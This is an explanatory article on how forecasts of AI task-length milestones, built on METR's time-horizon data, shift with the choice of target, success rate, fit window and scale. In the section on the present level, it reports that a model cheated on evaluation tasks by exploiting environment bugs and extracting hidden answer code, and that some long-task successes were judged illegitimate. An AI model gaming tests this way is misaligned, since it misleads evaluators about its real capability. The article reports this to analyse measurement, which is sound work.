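# How forecasts of the time between two technological milestones depend on the definition of the gap

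## How a gap and a growth rate give a date

Trend extrapolation is a way of forecasting a technology from its past progress. A forecaster picks a quantity that has grown at a steady rate, such as the energy a battery holds per kilogram or the length of task an AI system can finish. The forecaster then works out the growth rate and calculates how long the quantity will take to reach a target level. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the difficulty is in defining the inputs. Two forecasters with the same data can name dates years apart because they define the target level, the technology's current level, or the growth rate differently.

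A *milestone* is a stated level of capability, cost or performance. A *gap* runs from a starting milestone to a target milestone, and its size is the distance between them on a stated scale, such as a factor of 1,000 or four doublings. The *growth rate* is how far the quantity moves along that scale per year. If growth is exponential, meaning that the quantity multiplies by the same factor every year, forecasters can instead give the *doubling time*, which is how long the quantity takes to double. Forecasters estimate the growth rate from past data, and the *fit window* runs from the first date in those data to the last.

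"Endpoint choice" can mean choosing the milestones that define the gap, which determines its size, or choosing the start and end dates of the data used to estimate the growth rate (the fit window), which affects that estimate. An AI system's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Asking about month-long tasks instead of week-long ones, for example, changes a milestone. Starting the data in 2023 instead of 2019 changes the fit window and therefore the estimated rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites doubling times of 196 days over 2019–2025 and 131 days since 2023, both from METR's updated series.

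### The formula

Let A be the value of the quantity at the starting milestone and B its value at the target. If the quantity grows exponentially at rate g, then t years after the start it stands at

x(t) = A · e^(gt)

The wait T is the time at which x(T) equals B. Setting A · e^(gT) = B, dividing both sides by A and taking logarithms leaves

T = ln(B/A) / g

The rate g is a continuous one, in log points per year. A quantity that doubles every year has g = ln 2, or about 0.69; one that grows by 50% a year has g = ln 1.5, or about 0.41, and not 0.50. Since the doubling time D is ln 2 / g, the same formula also reads

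T = log₂(B/A) × D

which is the number of doublings in the gap times the doubling time. For a quantity that falls, such as a price, both the logarithm and the rate are negative and the signs cancel.

The rate has to come from somewhere. In the simplest case there are two readings, x₀ at the opening of a fit window of W years and A at its close, so that g = ln(A/x₀) / W. Putting this into the formula gives

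T = W × ln(B/A) / ln(A/x₀)

The forecast time between the milestones is the distance still to go, divided by the distance covered during the fit window, times the length of the window. Forecasters with more data fit a line through all of it (Kwa and colleagues regress the logarithm of the time horizon on each model's release date), but the two-reading version is useful because it shows where each definition enters. Today's reading, A, is both the starting milestone and the end of the fit window, so overestimating it shortens the gap and raises the rate, while underestimating it does the reverse.

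Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days and put OpenAI's o3 model at a horizon of about 110 minutes with a 50% success rate. Their target was a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. The gap is a factor of 91, or 6.5 doublings. At 207 days per doubling, closing it would take 3.7 years from o3's release in April 2025, which gives a date at the end of 2028. The paper's central estimate was mid-2029. Most of the difference probably comes from the starting milestone, because the paper extrapolated from its fitted trend line and o3 lay above that line.

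### What moves the date

Doubling the target adds ln 2 / g to the wait, which is one doubling time, whatever the size of the gap. Halving the growth rate doubles the whole wait. Disagreements about the growth rate therefore matter more, relative to disagreements about the target, when the target is further away. Suppose a quantity doubles every year and the target is 1,000 times higher, or about ten doublings away. Doubling the target lengthens the wait from ten years to eleven, while halving the growth rate lengthens it to twenty. If the target is only four times higher, the same changes lengthen the wait from two years to three and four, respectively. If it is only twice as high, either change lengthens the wait from one year to two.

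The faster the growth, the less the forecast date depends on exactly where the target is set. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defends its forecast on this basis, arguing that a tenfold error in the absolute measurements would move the arrival date by only about two years. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at seven months each. For a technology that doubles every five years, the same error would move the date by nearly 17 years. But the argument holds only if the measurements are off by the same factor throughout the series. If they are right for short tasks and ten times too high for long ones, the slope is also wrong, and the resulting error in the date scales with the entire gap.

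### Changing the scale

The date on which a technology reached a milestone does not depend on the units used to measure it. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines the first-crossing time of a threshold y as the earliest time t at which capability x(t) is at least y. Relabeling the scale and the threshold together does not change this time, as long as the relabeling preserves order. Burtsev uses the definition to separate the placement of milestones on a capability scale from the process that carries a system between them, and the paper's results concern only the process.

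A forecast made beforehand, however, requires assuming that progress is steady, and progress that is steady on one scale is usually uneven on another.

Some changes of scale are harmless. Suppose a second metric is y = c · x^k, the first metric raised to a power and multiplied by a constant. The gap on the new metric is ln(cB^k / cA^k), in which c cancels, leaving k · ln(B/A). For the rate, ln y = ln c + k · ln x, and since ln c does not change over time, ln y grows k times as fast as ln x, at k · g. Therefore

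T = k · ln(B/A) / (k · g) = ln(B/A) / g

and the wait has not changed. It makes no difference whether one counts in minutes or hours, in the side of a square or its area, or (with k = −1) in dollars per unit or units per dollar.

Tadepalli's model relates the time horizon to the share of AI research work that only humans can do. Under its assumption about how work is spread over task lengths, that share falls as a power of the horizon, with an exponent k of about 1.31 in absolute value. The horizon grows at 1.93 log points a year in the paper's baseline, so the human-only share shrinks at 1.31 × 1.93 = 2.53 log points a year. A tenfold rise in the horizon takes ln 10 / 1.93 = 1.19 years. That rise reduces the human-only share by a factor of 10^1.31, or about 20.4. This reduction takes ln 20.4 / 2.53 = 1.19 years, so both measures give the same date despite their different rates.

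The forecast wait between two milestones stays the same if the scale on which progress is assumed to be steady is shifted or stretched, which is called an *affine* change. If that scale is the logarithm of x, multiplying x by a constant shifts it and raising x to a power stretches it. Any other change alters the wait for some pair of milestones, because two scales that give the same wait for every pair must have proportional distances, which makes one a shifted and stretched copy of the other. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, estimates each task's difficulty for AI systems on a scale whose zero point and unit are arbitrary. Choosing different ones is an affine change, so a forecast that assumes steady progress on that scale can use it, as long as the gap and the rate are both in its units.

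Adding a constant to the quantity itself breaks the invariance. The ratio (B + c) / (A + c) is not B/A, and if x grows exponentially then x + c does not. For example, Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems with human estimates of how long each fix would take. They got a doubling time of around 70 days, against 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. METR suspects this is partly because the estimates assume an engineer who already knows the code. Leaving out the time to get familiar with the code makes a short task much shorter in proportion to its length, but hardly changes a long one.

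A hypothetical example shows how much the definition of task length can matter. Suppose a system has gone in one year from five-minute tasks to one-hour tasks, and the target is ten-hour tasks. Task length grew by a factor of 12 in the past year and must grow by another factor of 10, so at the same rate the wait is ln 10 / ln 12 = 0.93 years. If every task also includes half an hour of familiarisation, the same three tasks last 35, 90 and 630 minutes. The past growth factor falls to 2.6, the remaining factor falls to 7, and the wait rises to 2.06 years, although the system and the work are the same.

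### A worked example: from 10% error to 1%

Percentages cause the same difficulty, but it is easier to miss. Suppose a system answered 20% of the questions on a test wrong a year ago and answers 10% wrong today. When will it answer only 1% wrong?

One could measure the system's progress by its accuracy in percentage points, by its log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones), or by the number of times its error has halved. The ratio of right answers to wrong ones went from 4:1 to 9:1 and has to reach 99:1.

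| Scale | A year ago | Today | Target | Covered last year | Still to go | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 80% | 90% | 99% | 10 points | 9 points | 0.9 years |
| Log-odds | 1.39 | 2.20 | 4.60 | 0.81 | 2.40 | 3.0 years |
| Error, in halvings | 20% | 10% | 1% | 1 halving | 3.32 halvings | 3.3 years |

All three scales fit the data perfectly because there are only two readings, and each scale needs just one rate to connect them. So the data provide no basis for choosing between a wait of under a year and one of more than three.

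A straight line in accuracy reaches 100% after one year and an impossible 110% a year later, so it is unsuitable this close to the ceiling. Choosing between log-odds and halvings of the error rate is harder, and the choice matters more as the target error rate gets lower. The wait for 0.1% error is 5.8 years using log-odds and 6.6 years using halvings.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, give a reason to favour halvings of the error for language models. They argue that the error falls roughly as a power of training computation, so if that computation grows exponentially, each halving takes the same time. Their derivation treats the words of an answer as independent draws and ignores any error that no amount of training removes. The argument supports halvings as a starting point, but someone with a longer series should check it against the data.

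The same paper connects error to task length. If a task consists of n steps, each of which fails independently with probability ε, the longest task that a system finishes with probability q has

n = ln q / ln(1 − ε)

steps, which for small ε is close to −ln q / ε. Treat the percentages in the example as failure rates per step and set q at one half. The system could manage 3.1 steps a year ago, manages 6.6 today, and needs 69. Exponential growth in the number of steps then gives a wait of 3.1 years. Had n been exactly proportional to 1/ε, the wait would have been the 3.3 years from the table, by the invariance under powers; the discrepancy arises because the approximation is rough at an error of 20%.

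Every row of the table takes its gap and its rate from the same scale. Mixing scales gives a number that is not a valid forecast on either one. In the example, the error has to fall tenfold, and accuracy grew by 12.5% last year (from 80 to 90). Dividing ln 10 by ln 1.125 gives 19.5 years, but this combines a gap measured in error with a growth rate measured in accuracy.

This mistake is easiest to make when the two metrics share a name, and many metrics are called "AI progress". In Tadepalli's baseline, the time horizon grows at 1.93 log points a year, while efficiency, the work that AI systems do per unit of computation on tasks they can already do, grows at 0.92. Someone who uses the efficiency rate to estimate when the horizon will be ten times longer will get 2.5 years instead of 1.2. The paper notes that the underlying level of technology "has no natural units", so it uses ratios of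 growth rates, in which the arbitrary unit cancels.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

This kind of forecast can be wrong because its author and its reader understand the milestone differently, because the measurements are inaccurate, or because past trends do not continue. An error bar around the date usually covers only measurement error.

Metrologists call the first problem *definitional uncertainty*. The international vocabulary of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines this as the part of measurement uncertainty that results from the finite amount of detail in a definition. It is the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of that quantity, and changing the detail produces a different definitional uncertainty. "One per cent error" doesn't specify which questions count, how many attempts the system gets, or whether the best system or a typical one must reach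 that level. In a forecast, the choice of scale adds further uncertainty, which is more than two years in the example above.

Suppose the 20% and the 10% in the example each came from a separate random sample of 500 questions. Measurement uncertainty then gives the 3.3-year wait a standard error of about 0.9 years. Most of this comes from today's reading, which sets both the start of the gap and the end of the fit window. With 50,000 questions in each sample, the standard error drops to about 0.09 years, but the spread between the scales stays the same.

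Kwa and colleagues give a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days for the time horizon's doubling time, so the 6.5 doublings from o3's horizon to one month would take between 3.0 and 4.3 years. They are more confident in the growth rate than in any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models' horizons by roughly the same factor, which doesn't change the growth rate.

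Uncertainty about the future trend is uncertainty about whether g will stay the same. Kwa and colleagues say that their chart of uncertainties leaves out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether their tasks resemble real work, and that these two account for most of their uncertainty. Any forecast that estimates uncertainty by resampling past data has the same limitation, because resampling cannot show what will happen after the data end.

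The simplest assumption is exponential growth, in which the doubling time stays constant and the logarithm of the quantity follows a straight line. AI Futures Project's *Beyond the Last Horizon* calls such a line "a great place for a forecast to start". In superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. A comment on the forum thread *METR measuring AI ability to complete long tasks* proposes that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite time. In levelling-off growth, the quantity slows as it approaches a ceiling and never reaches a target above it. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve of this kind to METR's horizons. The three can be hard to tell apart when fitted to data from a short period.

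The trend can also speed up or slow down because one of its causes changes. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, observe that time horizons and training computation both grew at constant rates over 2019–2025. Their model of the two implies that horizon growth must be proportional to growth in computation. Using OpenAI's projection of its future computation, which grows more slowly, they forecast that AI systems will reach month-long tasks at an 80% success rate seven years later than a straight extrapolation gives. They assume that AI systems will not speed up AI research enough to make up for the slower growth in computation, which excludes one of the main reasons other forecasters give for expecting the trend to steepen.

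## AI task length: the target, the success rate and the years fitted

For METR's 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from single steps that take a person a second to projects that take 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals and defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. If one engineer needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For 21 tasks without a timed attempt, they estimated the length themselves.

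AI agents then attempt the same tasks. An agent is a model together with the software that lets it run commands and see the results. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task and marked every run as a success or a failure. For each agent they fitted a logistic curve, which gives the chance of success on a task of length t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of one hour and β = 1, an agent should succeed in 80% of attempts at 15-minute tasks and 20% of attempts at four-hour tasks. With β = 0.6 the figures are 70% and 30%.

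A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where METR posts its current figures, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

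In the 2025 paper's trend line through these horizons, the horizon doubles every 207 days and reaches month-long tasks (167 working hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. That forecast is now out of date because METR has changed its tasks and newer models have changed the trend.

### The years fitted

In January, METR (2026) moved to a suite of 228 tasks, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It estimated new horizons for 14 models and published doubling times fitted over three different periods.

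| Models released since | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year, new suite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17 times |

The new-suite figure for 2019 onwards uses the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, models that METR did not test again. METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the 130.8-day figure but no interval for the 88.6-day figure.

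Changing the tasks did not affect the long-run doubling time but shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. On the new suite, the estimated task lengths for two versions of GPT-4 were 35% and 57% lower than before, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were 55% and 11% higher. Lower estimates for the earlier models and higher estimates for the later ones both make the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and therefore a slightly different trend.

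The difference between 131 and 89 days comes largely from slow progress in 2023 and early 2024. The horizon rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about five minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024, which is half a doubling in 14 months. A fit that starts in 2024 leaves out most of this period but includes the rapid growth that followed. Part of that growth was across task lengths of 2 to 30 minutes, a range in which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems.

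An error in the first or last reading also changes the doubling time more when the window is short. METR timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the length of the others. If those estimates are too long and the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was half the reported 320 minutes, each window would contain one fewer doubling. There are about 13 doublings between GPT-2's two seconds and the reported figure, and six between GPT-4o's five minutes and that figure. Losing one would lengthen the long-run doubling time from 196.5 days to about 213, and the doubling time since 2024 from 88.6 days to about 106. This adjustment uses only the first and last readings of each window.

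A short window contains few models, so the estimated doubling time also depends on which models are included. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 and 185 days for 2024. METR's figure for the two years together, using the same older task suite but adding models from the following months, was 109 days, shorter than either. Estimates from pairs of consecutive releases vary even more. The horizon grew at a rate of one doubling about every 190 days from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, and about every 65 days from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

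Fitting only recent years is still defensible. Kwa and colleagues saw o3's position above the long-run line as a possible sign that growth has been faster since 2024. A forecaster who believes the causes of progress changed around then has little reason to include data from 2019. But the 89-day rate is based on so few models that it is better used as the fast end of a range than as a central estimate.

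All the doubling times in the table predate a correction that METR made on 3 March 2026. METR (2026) explains that its software had penalised steep slopes when fitting the curves (regularization), which made every curve too shallow. This tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones, by up to 20% for recent models, and both errors made growth look faster than it was. Lowering a recent model's horizon by 20% removes about a third of a doubling, which would lengthen the doubling time by around 5% in a window of six doublings.

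METR has since added newer models to the fit, which roughly offset the correction and left the doubling times close to their January values. Poleg, using METR's results file for 26 models, lists doubling times of about 188 days over all years and 129 days since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the same 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158.

In November 2026, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that needs judgment. For example, AI systems designed evaluations for METR's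 staff, who found none of them useful. As the January change showed, a horizon measured on a different mix of tasks is a different quantity, so forecasters should not add new measurements to an old trend line unless METR has also re-estimated the earlier models.

### From twelve hours to a month or a year

After the correction, METR puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. A target of 167 hours is 3.8 doublings away, and one of 2,000 hours (one working year) is 7.4. The dates below are counted from the model's release in early February 2026.

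| Doubling time | 167 hours | 2,000 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 196.5 days (since 2019) | 2.0 years, February 2028 | 4.0 years, January 2030 |
| 130.8 days (since 2023) | 1.4 years, June 2027 | 2.6 years, September 2028 |
| 88.6 days (since 2024) | 0.9 years, January 2027 | 1.8 years, November 2027 |

Changing the years fitted moves the forecast date for month-long tasks by 13 months and the date for year-long tasks by 26 months. The starting horizon includes the March correction and the growth rates do not, but the mismatch is small. Replacing the doubling time of 196.5 days with the later estimate of 188 brings the date for month-long tasks forward by about a month, and replacing 130.8 days with 129 brings it forward by about a week.

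The uncertainty in the starting horizon is larger. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and says that she doesn't take the specific number literally. She points out that the suite has few very long tasks, whose lengths are more often guesses. The interval spans 3.6 doublings, so at 130.8 days per doubling, month-long tasks would arrive anywhere between July 2026 and November 2027. METR's suite at the time could not have shown whether the July date came true, because none of its tasks took more than 30 hours and METR has warned since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

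"A month of work" also needs a definition. METR counts working hours, so counting all 730 hours in a month adds 2.1 doublings to the forecast, or nine months at the middle rate. A long task also has to be a single piece of work. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or many copies of a model could divide them up.

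The forecast also depends on whose month of work the target means. METR's human times are closer to those of a new hire or contractor than to those of someone who knows the project. On a small set of METR's own software fixes, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If that ratio held at every task length, a month of a maintainer's work would be 5 to 18 months by METR's measure, and the target would be 2.3 to 4.2 doublings further away (10 to 18 months at 130.8 days per doubling). The ratio is probably smaller for long tasks, since a contractor has to learn the code only once.

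The kind of work matters more. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR puts horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower than those for software, a difference of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. METR also observes that most month-long human work involves other people, while its own tasks are self-contained. It is therefore unclear whether an agent with a very long horizon could do a whole job alone or only with the feedback that a manager gives an employee, and METR has no tasks that would settle the question.

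### Other success rates

Solving the logistic curve for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80%, this is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the distance from the 50% horizon into doublings:

log₂(p / (1 − p)) / β

which is 2/β at 80%. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, or 2.0 to 2.6 doublings. They also found that both horizons doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 and 207 days. At that rate, a model should do at 80% what an earlier one did at 50% after 14 to 18 months.

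The distance between the 50% and 80% horizons is greater for Opus 4.6. METR's adjusted 80% horizon for the model is 1 hour 16 minutes, 9% above the unadjusted one, which must therefore be about 70 minutes. That is a tenth of the 50% horizon, or 3.4 doublings below it, and implies a β of about 0.6. The lag between the two success rates is then 22 months at a doubling time of 196.5 days, 14 months at 130.8 days and 10 months at 88.6 days.

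Reaching month-long tasks at 80% success takes 7.2 doublings from those 70 minutes, almost as many as the 7.4 needed to reach year-long tasks at 50%. At 130.8 days per doubling, requiring 80% success instead of 50% moves the forecast date for month-long tasks from June 2027 to August 2028.

The calculation assumes that the curve keeps its slope, which METR can't measure well. Each model's curve has only two parameters, so it cannot fit short and long tasks separately. A model that improves on very long tasks can get a flatter curve, and therefore a lower 80% horizon, without getting worse at anything. Failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours, reducing the distance between them from 3.4 doublings to about 2.

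### Why there is no 99% horizon

Some work is worth handing to an AI system only if the system almost always succeeds, but METR says its data cannot support an estimate of the 99% horizon. Measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, and the January suite has 228 in total. So many tasks are needed because a system that fails 1% of tasks still has a 5% chance of passing 300 in a row. Repeating the same tasks wouldn't help much, because an agent that succeeds at a task once usually succeeds again.

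The tasks would also have to be almost free of mistakes. If 2% of them are broken or unfair, even a perfect system scores 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon is zero. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar rate to those at 50% and 80%, but a forecast also needs the size of the gap.

One way to fill in the gap is to assume something about how agents fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. The chance of finishing a task of length t is then

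p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

and h is a half-life, as in radioactive decay. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of doing Monday's work has a 25% chance of doing Monday's and Tuesday's. This would happen if a long task were a chain of steps and failing any one of them ruined the whole.

Under this model, the horizon at success rate p is h × ln p / ln 0.5, where h is the 50% horizon. This is about a third of h at 80%, a seventh at 90% and a seventieth at 99%. Ord estimated that, with a doubling time of seven months, the 80% horizon would reach a given length about one year after the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon two years after and the 99% horizon four years after. Each further nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, would take another two years.

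The next table compares Ord's model with the logistic curve. For each success rate above 50%, it gives the number of doublings between the 50% horizon and the horizon at that rate, and the time those doublings take at 130.8 days each.

| Success rate | Constant chance of failure | Logistic, β = 1 | Logistic, β = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 1.6 (7 months) | 2.0 (9 months) | 3.3 (14 months) |
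| 90% | 2.7 (12 months) | 3.2 (14 months) | 5.3 (23 months) |
| 99% | 6.1 (26 months) | 6.6 (28 months) | 11.0 (47 months) |
| 99.9% | 9.4 (41 months) | 10.0 (43 months) | 16.6 (71 months) |

The columns differ because the models predict different failure rates on short tasks. In Ord's model, and in the logistic curve with β = 1, a task one tenth as long has about one tenth the chance of failure once failures are rare. With β = 0.6, it has about a quarter of the chance. Starting from Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of 12 hours, Ord's model gives a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while the logistic curve with β = 0.6 gives about 20 seconds. Nobody can choose between them using only tasks where success is near 50%.

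Ord found that his model fitted the 2025 data roughly as well as METR's curve, with one fewer parameter, though he did not run a formal comparison. His model predicts an 80% horizon a third as long as the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues measured a ratio close to this for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a quarter, but the ratio for Opus 4.6 was only a tenth. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Ord has since changed his mind and now thinks the chance of failure per minute (the hazard) falls as a task goes on.

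Zhao argues that horizon curves can't establish this either, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the other half. The hazard is constant within each task, but over the whole mixture the 50% horizon is 4.9 hours and the 80% horizon is about 44 minutes. The ratio between them is nearly 7, whereas either kind of task alone would give 3.1. Zhao proves that any logistic curve with β below 1 is compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard within tasks. At β = 1 the hazard can only be constant or rising, and above 1 it can only be rising.

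Repeated runs give more information about the hazard. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a 30-minute task are as risky as one run of an hour-long task, so the two-run horizon, the length at which both runs succeed half the time, is exactly half the ordinary horizon. It is less than half if the hazard falls as a task proceeds, because the second run repeats the riskiest stretch, and more than half if the hazard rises. In METR's records of individual runs, Zhao finds evidence of a rising hazard for five frontier models on the old suite. On the new suite, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The conclusions depend on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data, and the same pattern could appear because human time is a loose measure of a task's difficulty for AI systems.

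For forecasts of high reliability, the mixture may matter more than the direction of the hazard. An 80% success rate can mean 80% of all attempts at tasks of a given length, or 80% of attempts at a typical task of that length. Zhao cites a model by Moss in which the choice between these definitions changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten, which is 3.3 doublings, or 14 months at the middle rate. If most failures come from particular tasks that an agent can't do, a user who can recognise those tasks could get 99% reliability on the others well before the average success rate reaches that level.

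Reliability can also mean success on all of several attempts. Zhao reports a finding by Merlet Echavarría that the ordinary horizon is about 2.4 times as long as the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four of four runs. The difference is 1.3 doublings, or five to six months at the middle rate, so for a model like Opus 4.6 this standard is much easier to meet than 80% success.

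### What counts as the present level

A forecaster has to decide how good today's systems are before counting doublings. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

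METR normally marks cheating attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because it left no data for several informative long tasks. The dates below start from METR's report of 26 June 2026 and assume the horizon doubles every 130.8 days.

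| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 167 hours | 2,000 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failure | 11.3 hours | November 2027 | February 2029 |
| Discarded | 71 hours | December 2026 | March 2028 |
| Success | over 270 hours | already reached | by July 2027 |

Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes 4.6 doublings, more than it takes to go from Opus 4.6 to month-long tasks. At the three January rates, those 4.6 doublings would take 1.1, 1.6 or 2.5 years.

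Neither extreme measures ability cleanly. A model that took a forbidden shortcut might have been able to do the task without cheating, but finding the answer in a hidden file doesn't show that it could. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend. A forecaster who uses the trend to estimate today's level can't count that level as independent evidence that the trend has continued.

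The current horizon estimate is also the last point in the fitted period, so changing it can change the growth rate too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released 16 months before METR's report, had a horizon of 60 minutes. Growth from there to 11.3 hours implies a doubling time of 139 days, and growth to 270 hours implies 60 days. The wait for year-long tasks is then 2.8 years with the 11.3-hour estimate, compared with 2.7 years at the fixed rate, and six months with the 270-hour estimate, compared with one year at the fixed rate.

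Sol is an unusual case, but cheating affects other models' scores as well. Metavert reports that on tasks of more than eight hours, METR's reviewers judged that at least 16% of the runs scored as successes were illegitimate. The horizon also depends on which tasks are included. Without the publicly available tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, which adds about three months to any forecast at the middle rate. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop only shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

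The starting point is lower when the tasks are real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's logistic curve to these rates, with the two groups placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 51 minutes to 2.2 hours, a doubling time of about five months.

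Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data to argue that the 80% horizon on real tasks has grown far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The same rough curve supports his claim, with the 80% horizon rising only from about 13 minutes to 16. The curve is much flatter in October than in March because success improved a great deal on long tasks and hardly at all on short ones. But the 80% figures are much less certain than the 50% figures, because they require extending the curve far below the shortest tasks in these data. Month-long tasks are 6.2 doublings away from the 50% horizon of 2.2 hours in October 2026. If each doubling takes five months, AI would reach them in mid-2029, two years later than the June 2027 date calculated from Opus 4.6's horizon on METR's suite.

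## Whether equal steps on a capability scale are equal progress

Counting doublings treats the step from 3-minute to 6-minute tasks and the step from 3-hour to 6-hour tasks as equal progress. AI developers may not find the two steps equally hard. If they don't, a growth rate measured on one part of the scale gives the wrong date for a milestone on another part.

### From task length to difficulty

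METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI systems rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time people need. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, drop this assumption and reanalyse METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They model a system's log-odds of success on a task that takes people t minutes as

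α − β · f(log₂ t)

where α is the system's ability, β is a slope shared by all the systems, and f is a curve that converts human time into difficulty. METR's straight line is the case f(x) = x, except that METR gives each system its own slope. Nguyen and Fithian make f a monotone spline, a smooth curve of joined pieces that can bend but never fall, and fit the same one to all 26 systems. In a second version, each task also has its own difficulty, scattered around the curve, and tasks from the same family tend to resemble each other.

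The resulting curve is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. A system that can do 2-minute tasks succeeds almost as often on 30-minute tasks. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

To check that the bend wasn't an accident of the fit, they divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group using models fitted to the other four. Both of their models beat the straight line on all 12 scores used to assess the predictions, mainly because they did better on systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual systems the improvement is too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence comes from pooling them.

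A forecast that counts doublings of task length can be too short if recent progress crossed a stretch where difficulty rises slowly. Suppose, hypothetically, that difficulty rises by one unit per doubling, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it rises by a quarter of a unit. In two years, a system's horizon goes from 2 minutes to an hour, which is 4.9 doublings but only 2.0 units of difficulty. If ability keeps growing at the same rate in units of difficulty, the next three doublings, to eight hours, will take 3.0 years, whereas counting doublings would give a forecast of 1.2 years.

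This problem affects METR's published horizons less than the example suggests, because METR fits each one to a system's results on tasks of every length, which smooths over the flat stretch. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each system's ability α, shifted and stretched to match METR's axis, the points lay almost exactly on METR's horizons (R² = 0.996). Their own improved horizons matched METR's less closely. METR's trend line is therefore close to a plot of steadily rising ability with its axis labelled in task lengths.

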